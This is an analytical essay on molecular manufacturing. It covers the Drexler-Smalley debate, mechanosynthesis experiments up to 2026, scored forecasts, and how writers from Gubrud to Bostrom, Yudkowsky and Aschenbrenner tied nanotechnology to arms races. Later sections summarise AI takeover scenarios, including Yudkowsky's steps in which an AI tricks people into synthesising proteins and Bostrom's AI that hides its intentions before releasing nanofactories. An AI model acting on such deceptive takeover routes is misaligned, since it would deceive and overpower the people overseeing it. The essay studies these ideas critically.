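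Drexler also connected the dispute to security, writing that a country that failed to develop molecular manufacturing would in effect be disarming unilaterally, and that Smalley's claims of impossibility were confusing a serious debate. The security argument gives governments a reason to investigate the technology, but it has no bearing on whether the chemistry works.

### What calculation can settle

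Calculation can answer some of the technical questions. One is whether heat would shake a tool too much for it to hit the right atom. The typical distance x that a tool tip wanders in any one direction is:

**x = √(kT / s)**

Here T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and s is the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature, the tip of an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wanders by about 0.02 nanometres, well within Drexler's target of a tenth of a nanometre. If the arm is a hundred times more flexible, the tip wanders by 0.2 nanometres, which is longer than a typical bond between carbon atoms, so the tool could easily hit the wrong atom. Fabricators would therefore need very stiff parts.

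Calculation can show whether a finished structure would hold together, but not whether anyone can make the tools to build it or how often a real machine would malfunction.

A National Research Council committee reached much the same conclusion in the National Academy of Sciences' *A Matter of Size* (2006). Congress had asked for a study of self-assembly, but the committee also spent about four pages on molecular manufacturing. It found the idea hard to evaluate because many of the key steps had not been demonstrated, and it concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that molecular factories might achieve.

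The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to studies of elevators that would climb carbon nanotube cables into space. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator. The comparison therefore leaves open whether Drexler's proposals will be realized.

The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments and connect them to the theory. In *National academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the Foresight Institute welcomed this as support for further work. That is a fair reading, but the committee also wrote that the theoretical arguments did not yet amount to a research plan.

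GiveWell noted in 2015 that the committee had identified no specific flaws in Drexler's calculations. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But according to GiveWell, the Society's report cited little on the subject beyond the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of one Harvard chemist.

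### Placing atoms by machine

The most relevant new experiments come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. The scientists who worked on them include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, longtime advocates of molecular manufacturing.

The method reverses an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a sharp metal needle over a surface. Researchers seldom know exactly how the atoms at the needle's tip are arranged, which makes chemical reactions hard to control. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) introduces a version in which specially designed molecules stand on one silicon surface while a flat silicon chip moves above them. Each molecule first helps to image the chip and then reacts with it as a tool. The team used such tools to remove hydrogen atoms from the chip.

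Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, went on to add carbon. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to create a reactive site and stripped a protective iodine atom from the tool to expose a pair of carbon atoms. They then switched off the voltage and moved the chip towards the tool in steps of 0.05 nanometres. After a bond had formed, they pulled the chip away, and the carbon pair usually stayed on it.

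The team placed nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms, in the shape of an X. They also added second pairs on top of earlier ones to make four-carbon chains. Building two chains side by side took four transfers, which succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, all four would succeed in about 70 per cent of attempts.

A second set of experiments supported Smalley's last objection, that pushing molecules together would often give the wrong reaction. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same tool on bare silicon, without preparing a site first. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 per cent. In many other cases it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. The calculated strengths of the two bonds most likely to break differed by less than 1 per cent, too little to predict the outcome.

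The team then built a tool for removing silicon. They replaced a germanium atom in the original tool with carbon, which made a stronger bond, and shortened the molecule's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. This supports Drexler's reply that chemists could avoid a wrong reaction by changing the molecules or the conditions. Very few reactions have been proven so far, but the number is growing.

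### How far this is from a factory

Even with no failures in 163 attempts, the true failure rate could still be about 2 per cent. Small failure rates add up quickly over many steps, as they do for a missile shield that has to stop every warhead. With a 3 per cent error rate per step, a 100-step structure has only a 5 per cent chance of being perfect. Drexler's example of a small replicator contained a billion atoms. If adding each atom took one step, the error rate would have to be below one in a billion for even a 50 per cent chance of a perfect copy.

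A factory could tolerate some errors by discarding bad parts and carrying spares. Blue and colleagues sometimes removed a stray silicon atom left by an earlier step, which they called a preliminary form of error correction. A factory would still have to find and repair mistakes automatically, and much faster than it made them.

Speed is an equally large problem. Cowie and colleagues took a new image after every small movement of the chip. If one transfer takes ten minutes, which is only a rough guess, the microscope adds an atom every five minutes on average. At that rate, a billion-atom machine would take about 9,500 years to build. Drexler's device would be about 300 million times faster.

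| | Experiments by 2026 | Drexler's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 18 carbon atoms in a pattern | A billion atoms in a small replicator |
| Speed | About one atom every five minutes (rough guess) | Over a million operations a second |
| Errors | 3 to 16 per cent when adding carbon to prepared sites | Fewer than one in a billion without correction |
| Temperature | −269°C for adding carbon, up to −196°C for removing silicon | About room temperature |
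| Tools | One carbon pair per tool | Tools that reload and work continuously |

Many microscopes could work in parallel, but each is a large machine that cannot make another microscope. None of the structures built so far can move or make anything. The experiments support the first step of Drexler's argument, that positioning can control a reaction, but they do not test his claim about self-copying factories.

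### DNA and proteins

Self-assembly can already produce much larger structures. Drexler and Pamlin (2013) showed one in *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* with about half a million atoms, almost 28,000 times as many as in the carbon X. In DNA origami, short strands of DNA fold a long strand into a planned shape. Dam (2026) reports in *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* that researchers have progressed from fixed shapes to devices that move, but that stability, scale and manufacturing still limit their use.

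Simple self-assembly can make many copies at once, but it limits how complicated the products can be. The National Academy of Sciences pointed out that it cannot correct errors, so fewer products come out right as the number of parts grows.

Drexler has proposed using these softer materials to build the first machines. According to GiveWell, he imagined a microscopic printer working in liquid, with a head that moved in steps of about a nanometre. It would unblock chosen sites on a surface so that molecules drifting past could attach there. The printer would be too flexible to position small molecules accurately, but it might build stiffer machines that could do so.

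Specialists disagree about this route. Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, thought soft materials were the more promising start but doubted they would lead to Drexler's hard machines. Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham preferred to develop microscopes, but expected this approach to work with only a limited range of materials. His view is close to Smalley's "short list", though such a list might be enough for a factory if it included good structural materials.

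### How the forecasts fared

In the 2003 Federation of American Scientists article, Phoenix had "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within 30 years, and thought it might take only ten. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s the technology would provide tools to fight poverty and disease. In the 2006 issue of Nanotechnology Now, the futurist Brian Wang put the nanofactory 5 to 15 years away, and Phoenix expected somebody to start a programme to build one within a few years.

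| Forecast | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smalley, 2001 | Never | Right so far, but time can only disprove it |
| Phoenix, 2003 | Within 30 years, perhaps 10 | Nothing after 10 years; the 30 years end in 2033 |
| Kurzweil, 2003 | Major benefits by the 2020s | Wrong so far, with three years of the decade left |
| Treder, mid-2000s | Almost certainly by 2020 | Wrong |
| Wang, 2006 | In 5 to 15 years | Wrong; the period ended in 2021 |
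| Phoenix, 2006 | A nanofactory programme within a few years | Probably wrong; GiveWell found no focused effort in 2015 |
| Vandermolen, 2006 | Perhaps in 10 to 50 years | Undecided until 2056 |
| National Academy of Sciences, 2006 | Atomic-scale chip patterning in industry in about 40 years, if past trends continued | Undecided until about 2046 |
| Drexler and Phoenix, 2015 | Perhaps within a decade, given heavy investment and an agreed approach | Did not happen, but neither did the investment |

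The National Academy of Sciences' figure is an extrapolation, not a prediction. Chip makers were producing wires 90 nanometres wide. Halving that width every five years would bring it, after eight halvings, to about a third of a nanometre, roughly the spacing of atoms. Wires that narrow would allow very fine patterns on chips, but making them would not produce a factory that could copy itself.

Phoenix's 30-year forecast still has seven years left. He expected a complete nanofactory to follow the first assembler in well under a year, so on his schedule the assembler could appear as late as 2032. The latest experiments give no sign that an assembler is that close.

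These results are a good reason to distrust enthusiasts' short-term forecasts, but they are weaker evidence about long-term ones, because only predictions of fairly early success could have failed by 2026. In the preface to the 2013 report, Dennis Pamlin forecast great changes in "less than a generation, maybe even just a few decades", which is too vague to score.

Supporters can argue that nobody paid for a serious attempt. Drexler told GiveWell that disagreement about feasibility was holding the field back, while Jones mainly blamed the difficulty of the science. The cost forecasts support Jones's view. He estimated in 2015 that $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field, whereas Phoenix had hoped $100 million might pay for the complete programme.

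### Has AI changed the estimates?

Wang assumed in 2006 that nanofactories would come before AI with human-level ability across a broad range of tasks, because he thought researchers would need nanofactories to study the brain closely enough to copy it. AI has instead advanced ahead of nanofactories. In *Engines of Creation at 40*, Ventura (2026) lists AI systems that design proteins, and laboratories where software and robots plan and carry out experiments on materials. He writes that the nanofactory remains a long-term goal.

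AI-designed proteins help most with the soft route, because Drexler's printer would need many parts that fit together precisely. AI is also beginning to help with microscopes. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has developed a system that moves individual molecules to build custom materials. Such automation could let many microscopes run day and night without an expert at each one.

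It is harder to tell whether specialists now expect molecular manufacturing sooner. Of the five people GiveWell interviewed in 2015, Drexler and Phoenix gave the shortest estimates, while Jones, Moriarty and Adam Marblestone of MIT expected dangerous or transformative versions to take longer. No comparable interviews appear to have followed the recent advances in AI.

A forecast made today has to account for two possibilities. Human researchers could succeed at roughly their present pace, though the record since 1986 makes success unlikely in the next decade or two. Alternatively, much more capable AI could do most of the engineering, and past progress is a poor guide to how long that would take. Even with such AI, someone would have to run experiments to find out which reactions work, since the bond calculations for the Ottawa team's first tool could not predict its behaviour.

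The people GiveWell interviewed thought that a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities would be extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless a government ran a secret programme. If they are right, rivals would probably have time to negotiate before the factories existed, though less if AI shortened development from years to months.

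## What did early superintelligence writers take from this work?

People writing about superintelligence encountered Gubrud's argument within about fourteen months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a teenager who hoped to build a self-improving AI, praised *Nanotechnology and International Security* in January 1999, and Nick Bostrom cited it in 2002. Both accepted its warning about arms races and concluded that superintelligence should arrive before molecular manufacturing, a conclusion Gubrud had not drawn.

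Influence is easy to overstate because two people can reach the same idea separately. Here, a link between two works is **cited** if the later writer names the earlier work at the relevant point, **acknowledged** if the later writer thanks the earlier author without saying what for, and **only similar** if the ideas or words match but the later writer names no source. A citation proves that the later writer knew the earlier work, but not that it changed their mind.

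### Gubrud on artificial general intelligence

In 1997 Gubrud already treated AI as a second route to the same arms race. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* he used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not need to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could run a mine, fly an aircraft or plan a battle.

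The definition suits an argument about war because human workers get tired, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars", whereas a government could order a fully automated economy to arm "without delay or resistance". Gubrud concluded that information technology alone might lead to "essentially the same dilemmas", even if assemblers proved unworkable. This is only partly convincing, because ordinary automated factories would double too slowly for a delay of a few hours to matter. But a government would still not face the human reluctance that slowed earlier arms races.

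Gubrud thought the worst case would be for AGI and molecular manufacturing to arrive together. AGI could speed up the design of nanosystems, and assemblers could build computers with far more capacity than a human brain. He also discussed Vernor Vinge's "technological singularity", the idea that self-improving AI could speed up progress beyond human understanding. Other writers feared that such machines would escape human control, but Gubrud was more frightened by a superior technology "committed to warfare and divided against itself", the kind rival states would build.

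The term AGI probably did not spread from Gubrud's 1997 paper, although the paper used it earlier. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to popularise the term, wrote in a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, that his colleague Shane Legg suggested it while Goertzel was looking for a book title. According to Goertzel, someone pointed out Gubrud's use a few years later. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites the 1997 paper in its own work on AGI, but that work came after the term had spread.

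### What Bostrom took from Gubrud

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He tentatively ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the ways humanity might suddenly die out, ahead of nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence. He mainly feared that a malicious person would release replicators that ate the biosphere. He wrote that even if defences could stop such an attack, an arms race between states would still be a danger.

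| Bostrom's paper | Gubrud's paper | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Arms races and crises would be less stable than with nuclear weapons | The analysis of both kinds of stability | Cited, with the wrong year (2000) |
| People predicted the nuclear arms race, and it still happened | The same point | Only similar, but in the paragraph that cites Gubrud |
| A note on further reading about managing nanotechnology | The whole paper | Cited |
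| Thanks for comments | None | Acknowledged |
| Security policy should move from "unilateral strength" to "an integrated international security system" | The same phrase, with a warning against unilateral "peace through strength" | Only similar, but almost certainly borrowed |

The grades measure how well the documents record a link, not how likely the link is. Bostrom gave no source for "integrated international security system", but he had read Gubrud's paper, and Gubrud had commented on Bostrom's. Both writers also contrasted the system with unilateral strength. Gubrud meant a single global regime, while Bostrom left the choice of policies open. Bostrom's paper also warned that a misguided world government might permanently stop technological progress.

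Bostrom also thanked Mike Treder and Robert Freitas. These thanks don't show that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology influenced him, because the first version of his paper dates from 2001 and the Center was founded in December 2002. Altmann's main studies of nanotechnology came even later. The reading list does include Admiral Jeremiah's 1995 talk and several works by Drexler and the Foresight Institute. Bostrom also presented an early version of the paper at a Foresight gathering.

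Bostrom's wording is stronger than Gubrud's. Gubrud called a crisis unstable if moving first would probably give "a significant advantage in any subsequent fighting". Bostrom wrote of "dominant incentives for striking first". In game theory, a dominant choice is the best one whatever the other side does.

Suppose a government values peace at 3 points, a successful first strike at 2, a war in which both sides strike at once at 1, and waiting while its rival strikes at 0. Striking first gives it an advantage in any fighting, but it should still wait if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50%. If it instead values a successful first strike at 4, striking is better however peaceful its rival seems. Inspections and reassurance could keep the peace in the first case but not in the second.

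Gubrud's definition covers both cases. Bostrom described only the second and gave no argument for it, though he may not have meant "dominant" in the technical sense.

### What Bostrom left out

Bostrom summarised the arms race in a single paragraph and left out most of Gubrud's reasoning. He wrote that crises would be more dangerous than in the nuclear age, but did not say what would happen to nuclear weapons. He omitted the shelters, interceptors, saboteurs and sensors that might defeat a nuclear deterrent. He also did not mention the disadvantage that grows with each lost generation of machines, or the mixing of rival forces in the oceans.

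Early superintelligence writers also left out Gubrud's doubt that any state would gain a decisive lead. This omission matters because Bostrom later recommended that a leading country or coalition be ready to use force.

The feared outcome also changed. Gubrud warned mainly of a world war, whereas Bostrom wrote that such a war could cause "global terminal destruction", without explaining how it would kill everyone. Gubrud had dismissed one weapon that might kill everyone, a germ designed to kill people with certain DNA. He thought it would endanger its makers, would probably be easy to defend against, and would be useless against an enemy whose machines did the fighting. This reasoning applies to armies that want to win, so it does little to answer Bostrom's fear of a person who only wants to destroy.

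Bostrom applied Gubrud's argument only to nanotechnology. In his paper, superintelligence is dangerous because its makers might give it the wrong goals, or because a small group might use it to impose their own values on the world. He did not consider rival states racing to build it, although Gubrud had warned that AI could cause the same instability even without assemblers. Shulman (2011) later wrote about an arms race in AI.

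### Bostrom's case for pre-emption

Bostrom argues for using force by imagining an emergency in which a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, and dangerous replicators are much easier to design than defences against them. Plans for the replicators may already be on the Internet, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers too because most of the research is public. Sooner or later, somebody will release a replicator. Bostrom concludes that the only option would be to stop the technology from spreading until defences are ready.

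Bostrom hoped most countries would accept temporary limits and close monitoring. If one refused, the others should try persuasion, then pressure, and finally force. He argued that they should treat the mere decision to develop the technology without enough regulation as an act of aggression, because it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles at random. He wanted any attack to be no larger than necessary and suggested compensating the country's people.

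The argument is strong if his assumptions are right. If 100 groups have replicators and each has a 1 per cent chance of releasing them in a given year, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. If controls leave only one such group, the chance falls to 1 per cent, which might give researchers time to develop defences.

The assumptions leave out how the target could retaliate. Bostrom urged people to discuss the moral case in advance, which might ease the reluctance that Gubrud expected democracies to feel about an unprovoked war. But Bostrom did not consider Gubrud's other obstacle, a large nuclear arsenal. The country that refused might be Russia or China, and Bostrom thought that an all-out nuclear war might destroy humanity. An attack could therefore cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent.

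Governments would also have to judge how hard defences would be to build before anyone had tried. If they were wrong, they would start an unnecessary war, as Phoenix and Treder later warned. A known policy of pre-emption would give countries a reason to hide their research, or to build the first assembler themselves so that they could enforce the policy.

This part of Bostrom's paper draws more on Drexler's idea of a "leading force", which would stop rivals from catching up, than on Gubrud's work. Bostrom names both writers in a note at the end of the passage, but only as further reading. Neither had argued that refusing controls was itself aggression.

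### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom also proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He thought bans would often fail, but that governments and researchers could influence the order in which technologies arrived. He wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology.

He argued that humanity would eventually have to face the dangers of superintelligence in any case. If superintelligence came before nanotechnology, it could advise on policy and help develop defences, shortening the period in which replicators existed without protection against them. If nanotechnology came first, it would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. He allowed one possible exception, because nanotechnology would make it easier to copy human minds into computers, and some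 people might prefer that route to superintelligence.

A little arithmetic makes the argument clearer. Let s be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe and n the chance that nanotechnology does so if it comes first. Let m be the smaller chance that nanotechnology causes one if a superintelligence is there to help. The chance of surviving both technologies is then:

**Superintelligence first: (1 − s)(1 − m)**

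**Nanotechnology first: (1 − n)(1 − s)**

Because m is smaller than n, the first result is always higher. If s and n are both 20 per cent and m is 2 per cent, humanity has a 78 per cent chance of surviving if superintelligence comes first and 64 per cent if nanotechnology does.

But this assumes that s is the same in both cases. If researchers hurry to finish before nanotechnology arrives, they will have less time to make superintelligence safe. If hurrying raises s from 20 to 40 per cent, the chance of surviving with superintelligence first falls to 59 per cent. In this example, that order has no advantage once s rises above about 35 per cent. Bostrom wrote that these dangers were unavoidable, but their size can still depend on how well people prepare.

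Gubrud's paper contains a different objection, which Bostrom did not discuss. Gubrud thought that if assemblers came early, the world would have a better chance to understand what self-copying factories meant. If assemblers came late, after advanced AI, the step from breakthrough to full deployment would probably be "too swift to control". Both men expected AI to speed up nanotechnology, but Bostrom thought this would shorten the period without defences, while Gubrud thought it would give governments less time to react.

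Bostrom's argument works best if a single, well-behaved superintelligence designs defences for everyone. If two hostile governments each had one, they could use them to design weapons, which would speed up the race that Gubrud feared. Bostrom would prefer responsible countries to stay ahead, but that does not solve this problem, since their rivals would try to catch up.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology took no clear side on the order of superintelligence and molecular manufacturing. In a 2005 newsletter hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the Center's writers said they were not experts on AGI and could not tell how soon it would arrive, if ever. They were confident only that molecular manufacturing was coming. AI has since advanced much faster. If nanotechnology is still decades away, fear of it is no reason for researchers to hurry with superintelligence.

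### Yudkowsky's deadline

Yudkowsky reached the same ordering before Bostrom did, and for a blunter reason. In *Re: Major Technologies*, a mailing-list post he wrote at 19, Yudkowsky (1999) called Gubrud's paper the "only halfway sane analysis" he had seen. He wrote that nanotechnology would be more destructive than nuclear weapons, give less visible warning during development, and be better suited to a first strike. He concluded that mutual assured destruction "won't work" and that threatened nuclear powers might attack first.

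Yudkowsky cited Gubrud and included the claim about deterrence that Bostrom later omitted. But he left out Gubrud's reasons for thinking that nuclear weapons would keep their power for some time, and described the destruction of the world simply as "the logical consequence".

A year later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed an institute that would help to create a "seed AI", a program that could redesign itself until it surpassed human intelligence. He called nanotechnology "the primary deadline" because he expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened, and he named Gubrud's paper as one of three sources whose arguments he had found convincing. The institute began in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Fear of a nanotechnological war was therefore part of the case for one of the first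 organisations devoted to superintelligence.

Yudkowsky estimated that, at the current rate of progress, nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010 and AI in 2020, so AI would have to arrive ten years sooner to catch up. He thought this was possible because AI was easier to speed up with extra money and effort, and he aimed to finish it by 2010, or preferably 2005.

The forecast for nanotechnology failed badly, as the technology had not arrived by the end of 2020. Drexler told Wired magazine in 1995 that it would arrive in 2015. Partly on that basis, Yudkowsky first gave a 95 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, then moved his estimate earlier because of reports of breakthroughs and new investment.

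Yudkowsky's account of the war was also thin. He admitted that he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos" and could not find an explanation of the stages through which nanotechnology would develop. He expected organisations to use the first military applications for blackmail or attack, and individuals to try to seize control of them. These dangers are plausible, but listing them does not explain why war would follow within a few years, and a plan with such a short deadline needed that explanation.

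Yudkowsky also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would come first. In that case, he wanted self-sufficient survival stations in space, away from the fighting. Gubrud had called the hope of escaping into space "unrealistic fantasy", because an attempt to seize territory there would provoke a war that would follow the settlers and might even target them first. A small refuge is less provocative than an attempt to seize territory, but a frightened government might attack before it knew which one it faced.

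Yudkowsky's preferred backup was to design a seed AI in advance that would run on the far more powerful computers nanotechnology would make possible. Such a program could make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through more possibilities. This suggests a better argument than Bostrom's own for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, cheap computing power might let people create superintelligence without understanding it well, which would make it more dangerous. Gubrud had also expected assemblers to cause a sudden jump in machine intelligence, but Yudkowsky did not credit him with the idea, so the similarity does not establish influence.

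In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) later criticised how he had reached his plan. He had noticed the danger of nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about whether defence would be easy. He then decided to develop AI first, as he had already planned, "but now, with a different reason". He regretted keeping his old conclusions instead of rethinking them. Gubrud's paper may therefore have given him a new justification and a deadline without changing what he intended to do.

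Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky on badly programmed superintelligence but not on the order in which technologies are developed, so the only link between their arguments about that order is similarity. Both also relied on the same conference paper about the arms race, so their agreement on it is weaker evidence than two independent conclusions would be.

### From a weapon of states to a tool of AI

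The clearest early link from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology to the superintelligence writers is modest. In *More Dangers from Molecular Nanotechnology*, Michael Anissimov (2004) added a list of risks to the Center's own and told readers to start with the Center's page. Anissimov also wrote about superintelligence, so this counts as a cited link, although it concerns nanotechnology and not AI.

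The 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* contains Phoenix and Treder's chapter, *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, and Yudkowsky's chapter on AI, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. Yudkowsky (2008) gave nanotechnology a new role as a tool that an AI could use to gain physical power.

Yudkowsky described one way this might happen:

1. The AI learns to design proteins that fold into useful shapes.
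2. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order.
3. It pays or tricks someone into mixing the contents of the vials that arrive.
4. The proteins form a crude machine that can take instructions, perhaps from sound waves.
5. That machine builds better ones, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

He imagined that all this might take about a week.

This scenario requires no arms race between states and doesn't involve nuclear deterrence. Retaliation may not frighten an AI that has no cities or population to lose, which is close to Phoenix's point about terrorist groups. The value of being first remains from the older argument. Yudkowsky thought the future might depend mainly on the first AI to become powerful enough to build such technology quickly. Gubrud had expected other countries to catch up with any leader, but they might have no time to catch up with a machine that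 thought far faster than people.

*Total Nano Domination*, part of a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, discusses another way a lead might last. A group with nanotechnology could make much of what it would otherwise buy from suppliers, so it would depend less on the outside world. Gubrud and Treder made a similar point about self-sufficient countries, but their worry was that these countries would lose trade as a reason for peace.

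Yudkowsky's one-week schedule has the same weakness as Phoenix's 40 days from the first fabricator to a nanofactory, because it allows almost no time for failed designs. AI has since become very good at designing proteins, so the first step looks far more realistic than it did in 2008, but nobody has built the programmable protein machine that the last two steps require. *For FAI*, a later forum discussion about how to argue for "friendly AI", includes the objection that the scenario makes the danger harder to believe. A smarter-than-human AI could out-plan and manipulate human institutions without nanotechnology, and readers who doubt that tiny robots are possible may dismiss the rest of the argument.

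## Does superintelligence writing still depend on the nanotechnology argument?

Superintelligence writing mostly no longer depends on the nanotechnology argument. Since about 2009, writers on superintelligence have expected a decisive military lead to come from AI that speeds up research, and this argument holds even if nobody can build a nanofactory. But when they name weapons that might defeat a nuclear deterrent, they often describe the ones Gubrud imagined in 1997, usually without citing a source or mentioning Gubrud's reasons for doubting that such an attack would happen.

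### From faster factories to faster research

Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, examined how far the control of nuclear weapons resembles the control of software as capable as skilled humans. Several writers had called for regulation to slow the development of such software and leave more time to make it safe. Their opponents replied that competition between countries would defeat any regulation, and some pointed to the failures of nuclear non-proliferation.

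Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong explained how an intelligence explosion could produce a military advantage. They were more concerned about the speed of research than about drones or other direct uses of AI in war. They did not expect direct uses to upset the balance between leading powers, because a country slightly behind could still deter attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. With faster research, however, a country only months behind might fall many technological generations behind before its own AI began to improve itself. They thought a gap that large was much more likely than a gap of one generation to let the leader "safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals". They did not name a weapon that would do it.

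Suppose AI makes one country's research S times faster, and its rival carries on at the ordinary speed for another L years before catching up in AI. The leader's advantage, measured in years of ordinary progress, is then:

**L × (S − 1)**

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade unless governments or companies agree to slow down. That makes S equal to 10, so a six-month lead is worth 4.5 years of ordinary research and a two-year lead is worth 18 years.

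In Gubrud's race, the country that starts late catches up in numbers once both sides run out of material or energy. A gap in knowledge can last until research slows down, but spies may close it much sooner. Shulman and Armstrong noted that the first five nuclear powers tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. They also noted that espionage helped the Soviet Union, and that Britain benefited from its part in the American project.

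Gubrud doubted that any country would gain a large lead over rivals only a few years behind. Shulman and Armstrong answered this doubt by explaining why the leader could be far ahead even if the gap were only months, which they accepted it might be. They replied only indirectly to his doubts about whether politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal and whether early versions of the technology could defeat one. They argued that keeping the leader's monopoly would take far fewer resources and lives than keeping the United States' atomic monopoly after 1949 would have. That is true only if the disarming attack works, which Gubrud doubted.

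A country also has to turn a new design into a weapon, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Even a brilliant idea for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. A country with a six-month lead has six months to do all this, however quickly its AI can invent things.

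Shulman and Armstrong added the danger, which Gubrud had not emphasised, that a hurried competitor in an AI race might build a system nobody can control, whereas owners control the factories in Gubrud's race. Everyone would suffer from such an accident, but only the winner would gain from the speed.

Other parts of their argument resemble the nanotechnology studies more closely. They thought a treaty would be hard to verify because AI research needs no rare materials, a point Vandermolen had made about nanofactories. They also suggested that a country with a decisive advantage might use it to enforce safety rules on everyone else, much like Drexler's leading force. They cite neither Drexler nor Gubrud. They do cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, which had cited Gubrud on arms races, but as a source on the dangers of AI.

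### Nanotechnology in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to bring complete control of the world. He also asked whether the United States could have used its atomic monopoly to stop every other country from getting the bomb.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the book for the claim that the first state or group to reach superintelligence could take over the world. It also cites the book on preventive war, which states have sometimes started because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

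Molecular nanotechnology appears in the book mainly as a tool an AI might use for itself. In one scenario, an AI that has hidden its intentions spreads nanofactories around the world, which all begin producing nerve gas or mosquito-like robots at the same moment. This is much closer to Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario than to Gubrud's war between states. Bostrom thought an AI could also win by manipulating politics or by taking over existing weapons, so his argument does not require nanotechnology.

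Bostrom still wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, as he had in 2002. But he now also discussed how a later arrival would give researchers more time to learn to control superintelligence.

### The same weapons from robot factories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was much more specific about how a nuclear deterrent might fail. He wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that better sensors could find mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of "mouse-sized autonomous drones" could slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

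These are three of the four methods Gubrud described. The fourth, deep shelters, is missing. Aschenbrenner's saboteurs are the size of a mouse rather than an insect, and ordinary robots replace assemblers. Aschenbrenner gives no source for any of the weapons in this passage.

Aschenbrenner supports the wider claim with the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If research runs ten times faster, a three-year lead produces a gap of 27 years of ordinary progress (30 years minus the three the rival makes), which is within the Gulf War range. He also calls it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". For a six-month lead to produce a 20-year gap, research would have to run about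 41 times faster.

Gubrud had used the same war to warn against this kind of reasoning, because the war showed nothing about a fight between equals. It also shows nothing about nuclear deterrence, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

Production grows far more slowly in Aschenbrenner's scenario than in Gubrud's. Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth could reach tens of per cent a year. At 30 per cent, output doubles every 2.6 years and a one-year head start gives an advantage in output of only 1.3 to 1, so most of the military lead would have to come from better weapons. Thousands of interceptors per missile might be enough if numbers were the only problem, but they do not help a defence that mistakes warheads for decoys.

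MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster growth. They estimate that a robot costing $100,000 could pay for itself in less than six months if it worked almost around the clock, and think that industrial output might eventually double in days or weeks. They also point out that if growth keeps speeding up, a small lead becomes larger. In their toy example, output at time t is e^(t²). A country that is one unit of time ahead then leads by a ratio of:

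**e^((t + 1)² − t²) = e^(2t + 1)**

The leader is about 20 times ahead when t is 1 and 150 times ahead when t is 2. The ratio stays constant in Gubrud's formula because the doubling time never changes. The units of time could be months or decades, and growth would stop when resources ran out, so the example is not a forecast.

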